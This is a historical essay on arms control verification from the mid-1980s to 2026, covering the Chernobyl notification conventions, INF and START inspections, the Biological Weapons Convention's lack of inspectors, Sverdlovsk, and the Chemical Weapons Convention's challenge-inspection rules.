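Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. On 15 January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000 and said the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection to verify it. Many Western officials thought the proposal was propaganda, since Soviet leaders had proposed general disarmament before. But it was a clear public offer of inspection, made three months before Chernobyl.

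On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine. Soviet authorities told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout and Sweden demanded an explanation. Contamination spread across much of Europe, and officials evacuated about 116,000 people from the surrounding area that year.

Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a state to tell its neighbours promptly about an accident that may spread radioactive material across a border, and the other covers emergency assistance. Negotiators could work this fast because the IAEA had the experts, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Those guidelines followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which had not led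 to a treaty because the fallout was negligible and stayed within the United States.

Chernobyl is the clearest case in this period of a shock turning prepared work into law. But the notification convention has no inspectors. It relies on governments' promises to report accidents, even though Chernobyl showed that a government might hide one. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

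Chernobyl's effect on arms control is less certain. Gorbachev and several of his advisers later said that the accident had shown them what even a small nuclear war would do, and how much harm Soviet secrecy caused. He had already proposed inspections in January, before the accident, but Chernobyl probably made it easier for him to overrule officials who wanted to keep foreigners out.

### American seismometers and the Stockholm agreement

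A private group set up the first foreign monitoring stations near a Soviet test site. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side's scientists would install seismometers near the other country's main test site. By July, Americans were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, less than 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk. They were working in a closed region without a treaty, although Khrushchev and Kennedy had argued in 1962 over where to put three unmanned stations.

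The stations could not catch the Soviet Union cheating, because it was not testing at the time, and when it resumed in February 1987 the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The recordings did confirm that the rock there carried seismic waves unusually well, and the project weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its soil. In 1988 each government measured one explosion at the other's test site, which helped them agree on the inspection rules that brought the 1974 threshold treaty into force in 1990.

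Meanwhile, 35 countries had been meeting in Stockholm since January 1984 to discuss how to make military activity in Europe less alarming. They had agreed in September 1983 to hold the conference, so Able Archer, which came later, was not the reason for it. NATO members wanted a right to inspect exercises, but the Soviet Union had long treated such requests as a cover for spying.

In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, travelled to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. According to Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator, Gorbachev sent Akhromeyev because the marshal had fiercely opposed the idea in the Politburo. Grinevsky told this story years later, and it flatters him. Still, sending Akhromeyev made it hard for Soviet generals to disown the concession.

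Under the Stockholm Document of September 1986, a state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Another state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse. The host had to admit four inspectors within 36 hours and let them stay for up to 48 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers made the first inspection of a Soviet exercise in August 1987, near Minsk.

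These rules would have covered the large troop movements that preceded Able Archer in the autumn of 1983, but not Able Archer itself, a command post exercise with too few troops in the field. If the war scare had inspired the rules, one would expect them to cover such exercises.

### Reykjavik and "anywhere, anytime"

Reagan had proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Many people thought this "zero option" was a bad joke, because the Soviet Union had hundreds of these missiles in place and the United States had none. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to accepting the zero option for Europe, and Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in principle. They also discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The summit collapsed because Reagan would not confine research on missile defence to the laboratory.

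On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles be tied to a deal on missile defence. In March the United States presented a draft treaty that would let inspectors go to almost any suspicious place at short notice, a demand that became known as "anywhere, anytime". Critics suspected that some US officials had made this demand because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

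Instead, the Soviet side accepted, and said the rule must also apply to private factories in the United States and to American bases in Western Europe. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies now faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors at their secret sites. Arms manufacturers worried about their designs, the administration had to consult allied governments, and lawyers doubted that the government could let foreigners search private property without a warrant. In August the administration withdrew the proposal. Frank Carlucci, who became Secretary of Defense that November, admitted that it looked harder the more officials thought about applying it at home.

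The retreat fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and it shows that both countries faced it. For forty years the Soviet Union had refused inspection to protect its secrets, which had allowed the United States to demand more inspection than it was willing to accept itself.

The retreat also mattered less because Gorbachev had agreed in July to ban the missiles worldwide, instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads on them outside Europe. If some missiles had remained legal, inspectors would have had to count them, and satellites could not have told a permitted one from an extra one. Under a complete ban, any missile in the open or any test flight would be a violation. A few hidden missiles would also be of little use to either side, because its crews could never practise firing them.

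### How the INF inspections worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It came into force on 1 June 1988 and gave the two countries three years to destroy their existing missiles.

Verification began with a data exchange. Each side listed its missiles and launchers, with photographs and dimensions, and every base, depot and factory connected with them. It then updated the figures every six months. From July to August 1988, inspectors counted what they found at the listed sites. These baseline inspections gave each side a starting total it had checked itself. Later teams watched the missiles being destroyed and visited closed bases to confirm that nothing was left.

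For thirteen years, each side could also make short-notice inspections of sites on the list, including closed ones. It could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, which comes to

(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 185

An INF inspection team gave at least 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country, but did not name the site it would inspect until 4 to 24 hours after landing. The host then had nine hours to take the team there. That left little time to hide a missile about 16 metres long, along with its launcher and crew.

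Inspectors used a different method at factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, and an SS-25 canister could have hidden an SS-20. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived at Votkinsk and monitored the factory gate day and night. They could measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray large shipments, and have up to eight canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

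By the deadline in 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Crews burned them, blew them up, crushed them or, in the first months, launched them. The treaty let each side keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, so neither had to find a way for inspectors to examine a warhead without learning how it worked. Inspectors had no right to enter sites that were not on the list, so each country still depended on its satellites and spies to monitor those.

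### Why Moscow agreed

The near-misses explain little of this. They happened under Brezhnev and Andropov, who made no comparable concession on inspection. Gorbachev said in February 1986 that the postwar world had perhaps never been as explosive as in the first half of the 1980s, so the general tension influenced him. But the American missiles in West Germany, some of which could have reached Soviet territory in minutes, were a constant and obvious threat even without false alarms.

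The change of leader fits the dates much better. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and more on the failing Soviet economy, and he needed calmer relations with the West to do it. He also thought that Soviet secrecy did more harm than good. From January 1986 he made one concession on inspection after another, while the American proposal to abolish the missiles had barely changed since 1981. This supports Vaynman's view that political upheaval inside a rival state creates openings for arms control.

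One chance event seems to have strengthened Gorbachev's position with his generals. On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a small aircraft from Helsinki to Moscow and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister and many other officers. Eight weeks later, with the generals in a poor position to object, he accepted the worldwide ban, though he might have done so anyway.

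The design of the inspections also mattered. Both governments could accept inspections of listed bases whose missiles were about to be eliminated, but not inspections everywhere. Without that limit, the two sides might have argued about spying again despite Gorbachev's willingness to allow inspections, this time with the Americans refusing.

### START I and the cuts of 1991

Baker observes that the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Talks on long-range weapons had begun in 1982. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules.

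START I adopted the INF Treaty's data exchanges, baseline visits, short-notice inspections and factory monitors, and its notices passed through the risk reduction centres. But START I allowed each side to keep thousands of weapons, which made inspection harder. Under SALT II, each side had judged warhead numbers from missile tests. Under START I, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and check that it carried no more warheads than declared. They viewed its front end with a cover over the warheads to hide their design. Each side also had to share the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. No crisis prompted these rules. Negotiators worked on the treaty for nine years and drew on experience with the INF inspections.

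A real crisis came three weeks after the signing. On 18 August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained Gorbachev at his holiday home and cut off his communications, including his link to the nuclear command system. The coup failed within days, but it left the Soviet Union falling apart, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across several republics. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts on 5 October. These were among the largest reductions of the nuclear age. The two leaders were able to act within weeks because they did not negotiate a treaty, but this left neither side with a right to check whether the other had carried out its cuts.

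## 1969 to 2026: biological weapons, from a treaty without inspectors to voluntary declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but gives nobody a right to inspect. Since it came into force, anthrax from a Soviet military plant has killed at least 66 people, defectors have revealed a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands, letters containing anthrax spores have killed five Americans, and a pandemic has killed millions. In response, the convention's members have agreed to nothing stronger than exchanging unverified reports each year.

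### Dead sheep and Nixon's decision

On 13 March 1968 a jet sprayed the nerve agent VX in a test at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Some of it drifted out of the test area, and about 6,000 sheep sickened or died in nearby valleys. The Army would not admit responsibility, though it paid the rancher who lost the most animals. A television documentary in February 1969 prompted Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, to ask what else the Army was making. That spring Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons, and President Nixon ordered one in May.

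On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The sheep deaths helped bring about the review but do not explain its result. A chemical weapon had killed the sheep, and Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation. He gave up biological weapons because his advisers saw little military use for them. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the wind and might infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Poorer countries could also learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Protests over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam gave Nixon a further reason to make a gesture.

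The idea of a treaty came from Britain, which suggested in August 1968 that negotiators in Geneva deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The British were trying to get round a deadlock over chemical weapons, not responding to the sheep deaths in Utah five months earlier.

### Why the convention had no verification

Britain's draft treaty of July 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate if a state complained that someone had attacked it with germs. It had no inspections of laboratories or factories, because British officials thought they could not work. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Nor can inspectors keep accounts of germs as they do of plutonium, because germs multiply. The number of bacteria after a time t is

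N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the number at the start and d is the time they take to double. If they double every 30 minutes, a single cell could have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, as long as the nutrients lasted. A state could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and regrow it from one hidden vial.

The Soviet Union opposed a separate biological treaty until March 1971. That August it and the United States presented identical drafts, which left out the British provision for investigations. The final text bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A state that suspects another of a violation may consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

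The United States accepted these terms easily because it had already given up the weapons unilaterally. Its officials thought a country that cheated would gain little from them, and they knew that Moscow would refuse inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control works best for weapons of little value. That seems to describe American thinking well, but the Soviet military valued these weapons more highly. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons.

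### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of what looked like pneumonia. Doctors soon identified anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away the hospital records.

Émigrés brought rumours of the outbreak to the West within months. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation and made its suspicions public. Moscow repeated the story about the meat. The convention gave the Americans no right to inspect the site, and a Soviet veto would have stopped the Security Council from investigating.

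Some Western scientists believed the Soviet account, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to renounce germ weapons. In 1988 he helped arrange for Soviet doctors to present their evidence to American audiences.

The proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said the military had caused it. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies, and they published their findings in 1993. The worst damage was in the lymph nodes of the chest, which meant the victims had breathed in the spores instead of eating them.

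Meselson led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. The team reported in 1994 that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from a military compound. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. The team estimated that the compound had released less than a gram of spores.

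Even after an accident killed dozens of people in a large city, the Soviet Union kept other governments unsure for thirteen years whether it was breaking the treaty.

### Reports that nobody checks

The convention's members agreed on their first confidence-building measures at a review conference in September 1986. They promised to exchange information each year about high-containment laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 countries met the following spring to work out the details.

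One of these measures was probably a response to Sverdlovsk. It called for states to report outbreaks that "seem to deviate from the normal pattern" in their type, development, place or time, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). The history does not mention Sverdlovsk, but when the measure was agreed, the outbreak there had been the best-known example of this kind for six years.

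It explains the date less well. The 1980 conference met just as the accusation became public, but agreed on nothing similar. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was in power, and his government had just accepted inspections of military exercises at Stockholm. His diplomats proposed that the convention's members negotiate a verification protocol, although the Soviet Union was still running its secret programme.

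The measure would not have exposed that programme. If it had existed in 1979, Moscow could have reported an anthrax outbreak and blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union filed reports from 1987 but left out its weapons work.

In 1991 the members widened the exchange to include reports on biodefence programmes, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any past work on biological weapons. They have since dropped the form on contacts between scientists but changed little else.

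In 2024, 113 states filed reports, the most ever (United Nations, 2025). That is about 60 percent of the membership, which reached 189 in May 2025. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed. By mid-August 2025 another 102 reports had come in, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier, though only 67 states met the April deadline. The number of states that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. About two-thirds of the states that filed in 2025 let only other governments see their reports.

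Governments rarely read each other's declarations. At a workshop in 2024, the UN asked the officials responsible for their countries' declarations whether they looked at those of other countries. Of the about 60 who answered, 29 percent said never, 30 percent said hardly ever, and 7 percent said regularly. These officials were interested enough to attend a workshop, so readership among all governments may be even lower.

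A small UN office, the Implementation Support Unit, collects and circulates the reports but has no mandate to judge whether they are true. Its head told delegates in 2025 that the reports were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Some states cannot produce a good report because the official in charge has no legal power to demand information from other ministries. *BWC confidence building measures* concludes that the exchange has done little to increase confidence that states are complying. More reports would not change that conclusion much, since the state with the most to hide in 1987 filed one.

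### Defectors and the visits to Russia

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had suspected, including work on plague bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet violation after the convention had failed to detect it.

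The British and American governments pressed Gorbachev in private. In January 1991 he let their experts visit four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts lied and obstructed them, but the experts still saw equipment far too large for ordinary medical research and a chamber for testing aerosols with explosives. A staff member at a Siberian institute let slip that it was working with smallpox, which it was not supposed to have.

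Soviet experts, including Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, visited four American sites that December. Alibekov's superiors had always told him that the Americans had a secret programme too, but by his own account he found no sign of one. He emigrated to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and gave a much fuller description of the Soviet programme.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other's experts visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Visits to military sites would follow. The three governments had gone much further in private than the convention's members ever had together, because a violation had been exposed. Without Pasechnik, London and Washington would not have known what to ask for. But Gorbachev and Yeltsin also badly wanted Western help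 and goodwill, whereas earlier Soviet leaders had flatly denied the accusations about Sverdlovsk.

In 1993 and 1994, teams visited civilian sites in Russia, the United States and Britain. The Russians chose plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, including one that the US Army had built during the Second World War to produce anthrax. The arrangement broke down when the three governments turned to military sites. Russia would not open its military laboratories, including the compound in Sverdlovsk, and insisted on rules that would have given it equal access to military sites in the West. The talks petered out around 1996, and the Russian laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

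### The protocol and the anthrax letters

Meanwhile, the wider membership had asked a group of government experts in 1991 whether anyone could verify the convention. They examined 21 methods, from satellite pictures and surveys of scientific journals to sampling and permanent monitors. They reported in 1993 that no single method would be enough, but that combinations could help show whether a state was complying. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

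Progress was slow. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) required each state to declare its activities to a future organisation within 60 days. Negotiators put square brackets around text they had not agreed on, which in this draft included the organisation, the number of days and the word "verification". By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete text. It provided for compulsory declarations, short visits to randomly chosen sites, and investigations of suspected violations. Host states would have kept a good deal of control over what visitors saw.

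On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. Supporters of the protocol thought that any such weakness came from the American concern for secrecy, because American negotiators had spent years weakening the visits to protect drug companies. But a weak inspection can be worse than none if a cheat can pass it and then cite the result as evidence of compliance.

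Other governments also had doubts. Iran and several others wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, which Western countries refused. Because the United States rejected the protocol, these governments did not have to say whether they would have signed it. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025), one of British observer Richard Guthrie's reports on the convention's meetings, the talks could have continued if the group had not worked by consensus.

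On 4 September 2001, American newspapers revealed some of the work that the US government had wanted to protect. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. American officials called both projects defensive and had not mentioned them in the country's annual reports.

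Two weeks later, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

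The letters did not revive the protocol, although they should have if shocks speed up agreements that negotiators have already prepared. A complete draft had last been revised four months earlier, the public was frightened, and a review conference opened on 19 November 2001. But on the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other delegations were so angry that they suspended the conference for a year, and it never produced a final declaration.

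The letters did not resolve the American objections to the protocol. They looked like the work of an individual, whereas the protocol would have let inspectors check on governments. Congress also responded to the letters by spending far more on biodefence, which gave the United States more laboratories that it did not want foreigners to see. A crisis can help get a drafted agreement adopted only if it changes the minds of those blocking it.

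### COVID-19 and the working group

COVID-19 killed far more people than any biological weapon has. No evidence shows that it was a weapon, and scientists and governments still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. The pandemic delayed the convention's review conference from 2021 to 2022, and the dispute about its origin worsened relations between the United States and China.

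In November 2021, during the pandemic, the American official Bonnie Jenkins proposed a working group on strengthening the convention, including on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events (2022) reported. The United States had refused to discuss verification for twenty years. The pandemic probably made the subject more urgent, but President Biden, who was more open to international agreements, had also taken office that January, and his administration might have made the proposal anyway.

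Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The UN's disarmament office said it knew of no such programme. In November 2022 Russia became the first state to use the convention's complaint procedure and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

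A month later the review conference set up the working group. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covered verification and allowed for "possible legally-binding measures", but every decision needed consensus. In December 2025 the group failed to agree on a final report and gave itself more time. The members' annual meeting followed immediately, but it opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections.

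In September 2025 President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" in the same speech. He had publicly named the pandemic as a reason for verification, and evidence of that kind is usually missing.

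Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other governments to use the opportunity instead of picking over the details. Trump gave few details about the verification system he had in mind, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that he had spent less than two minutes on the subject. When the working group met in August 2026, the American delegate objected to wording on verification and told the chairman that "the legally binding aspect" was a particular concern.

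Iran and Russia also objected at that session. After a bad first day, CBW Events asked in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) whether the negotiators needed "a shock to the system". By the end of the week they had at least provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

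The draft would set up a body to advise on science, another to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology, and a further working group to discuss verification, but it would not create inspectors. The delegates had agreed to take the topics for the verification discussion from the convention's first article, which covers germs, toxins, equipment and means of delivery.

The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with the report still unfinished. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported him as saying that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance.

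### Too hard to inspect, or too costly?

Biological weapons programmes are difficult to inspect. Less than a gram of spores killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and the equipment can be ordinary, as the Pentagon's small factory showed. Western intelligence underestimated the Soviet programme, which had tens of thousands of workers, until one of its directors defected.

Two investigations of the Soviet programme show that large programmes leave evidence. The experts who visited Biopreparat in 1991 learned a great deal even though their hosts lied to them, and Meselson's team reconstructed the Sverdlovsk accident more than a decade later from interviews, graves and weather records. Both had advantages that routine inspectors would lack, since Pasechnik had told the visitors where to look and the Russian government had confessed before Meselson arrived. Even so, inspectors would have a fair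 chance of detecting a state that was preparing to use germs on the scale that the Soviet Union planned, though they might miss a single hidden laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already provides for inspections of the chemical industry, whose products, like those of biology, have both peaceful and military uses.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. The percentage alone is not enough to show that, because some limits need no checking. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports the argument better. Russia ended the visits of the 1990s to keep its military laboratories closed, after both sides had shown that visits were possible. The United States rejected the protocol partly to protect its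 companies and its biodefence work.

The two explanations are connected. Because the tanks and germs used to make weapons also have peaceful uses, inspectors would need to see a great deal to reassure anyone, and much of it would be commercial or military secrets. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is therefore unusually severe for biological weapons.

Yet difficulty does not explain why governments have never asked anyone to assess the reports they already exchange. An office with a few more staff could compare the reports with one another and with published research, then ask governments about the gaps. This would require no new science and no laboratory inspections.

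## 1988 to 2013: chemical attacks, Iraq's hidden programme and stricter inspection

The best evidence that verification follows harm or the discovery of a hidden programme comes from Iraq. Its army gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and in 1993 governments signed a ban on chemical weapons with far stronger inspections than the ban on biological weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been working towards a nuclear bomb next to buildings that the IAEA regularly checked, and by 1997 governments had agreed to give the agency wider access. But the nuclear test ban that governments finished in 1996 had a monitoring network that scientists had been designing for twenty years, since before Iraq's attacks.

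### Gas attacks and drafts in Geneva

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and it did not provide for inspections. Negotiators in Geneva had been discussing a full ban since 1968. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed a draft without international inspections in 1972, and Britain proposed one that included them in 1976. The Soviet and Western blocs disagreed about inspections for the rest of the decade.

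By 1984 Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops on a large scale. That March, a UN team confirmed their use without naming Iraq. In April Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. Kenyon (2000) writes in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* that the return of gas to the battlefield made the talks more urgent. But the UN report cannot explain the American draft, because Bush had already announced the main American demands for inspection in February 1983 (Federation of American Scientists, *CWC Timeline*). In November 1983, fifty diplomats visited a chemical weapons destruction site in Utah to see how inspectors might monitor the work.

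The 1984 draft would have let inspectors enter government sites at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. Private owners of other sites could have refused, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, but delegations used it as the basis for a "rolling text", which they updated every year with the disputed wording in brackets.

In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at the sites where states would destroy their stocks, and under Gorbachev it went much further. In August 1987, seven months before Halabja, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted short-notice inspections without a right of refusal. This was probably the most important concession of the whole negotiation. That same month, the United States was withdrawing its own demand for such inspections from the INF talks. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical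 Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute written during the chemical weapons negotiations, attributes the Soviet change mainly to developments inside the Soviet bloc.

### Halabja and the Paris conference

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian forces had just captured, killing about 5,000 people. Journalists photographed the bodies in the streets, and Kenyon thinks the pictures did much to build public support for a ban.

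In September President Reagan proposed an international conference, and 149 states met in Paris the following January. They had agreed beforehand not to use the conference to accuse Iraq, so in their declaration they condemned recent violations without naming who had committed them. They also asked the negotiators in Geneva "to redouble" their efforts, according to the text in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France* (1989).

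The negotiators set up five working groups instead of three. Yet UNIDIR reports no significant progress in 1989 on any of the main political disputes, including how to inspect suspicious sites. Some Arab states had argued in Paris that they could not give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Six months after Halabja, France dropped a proposal to let states keep a small stockpile for most of the ten-year destruction period, but UNIDIR attributes this to the hostility of other delegations and a French policy review.

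Meanwhile, negotiators were learning how to inspect chemical factories. The main American chemical manufacturers' association had endorsed the treaty in October 1987, five months before Halabja. According to Kenyon, the industry's leaders did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, but they worried more about losing trade secrets. In 1988 delegations agreed to hold trial inspections in their own countries, and the United States inspected a private plant from 21 to 23 February 1989. The Soviet Union and others also held trials, and negotiators used the results to improve the rules.

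### The Gulf War and the last concessions

In September 1989 Bush, now president, proposed that the United States keep 2 percent of its chemical stockpile until every state capable of making the weapons had joined the treaty. His administration also wanted to keep the right to retaliate with gas. Then Iraq invaded Kuwait, and American troops prepared to fight an army that had recently used chemical weapons. Iraq did not use them against the American-led coalition.

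On 13 May 1991, less than three months after the fighting ended, Bush gave up both positions. He pledged that the United States would destroy all its chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force and would not use them even in retaliation. Bush (1991) said in his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* that the war had "once again raised the specter of chemical weapons" and strengthened his belief in a ban.

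A leader changed specific positions soon after a shock and cited it as his reason at the time, which is better evidence than most cases since 1945 provide. But The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* pointed out that Washington was partly removing obstacles it had created itself. The Soviet threat had also faded, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in June 1990 to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The war probably sped up the concession and therefore the treaty.

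It did not make Washington more willing to open its own bases. American officials reviewing the idea of "anytime, anywhere" inspections worried that inspectors would see unrelated secrets, such as work on stealth aircraft. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed new protections for inspected states, and some delegates saw this as a retreat. Negotiators completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993. It came into force on 29 April 1997.

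### Routine and challenge inspections

Each member declares its chemical weapons, its plants for making them, and civilian factories that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) seal the weapons and stay at the destruction plants while weapons are being destroyed.

For industry, how much they check depends on the chemical. Nerve agents and mustard gas have almost no peaceful uses, so a country may make no more than a tonne of such chemicals a year at its one main permitted plant. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas but also a solvent for printing ink, so factories may use it, subject to declarations and inspections. Inspectors choose at random among plants that make common chemicals such as phosgene. For these lower-risk plants, the most inspections a country must accept in a year is the smaller of

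3 + 0.05n and 20

where n is the number of such sites it has declared. A country with 100 sites would face up to 8 inspections, and one with 340 or more would face up to 20. This protects companies from constant visits, but it also means that a large chemical industry gets proportionally less scrutiny.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

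Once the team lands, the host can spend up to 24 hours negotiating the boundary of the area to inspect, and it has the final say. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start reporting on vehicles leaving the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the team to the boundary. In that time a host might move a truckload of shells, but would find it much harder to remove every trace of nerve agent from a factory. Inside the site, the host can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for listed substances. These rules, called "managed access", are a practical way to balance transparency and security. British officials had tested the approach in six practice inspections at highly sensitive sites.

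No state requested a challenge inspection in at least the first 24 years of the convention, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it. A request might force the accuser to reveal what its spies know, and an inspection that found nothing would help the accused. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". In November 2026 some members were seeking clarification about alleged chemical weapons in Sudan, a milder step under the same article of the convention (Sputnik, *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*, 2026).

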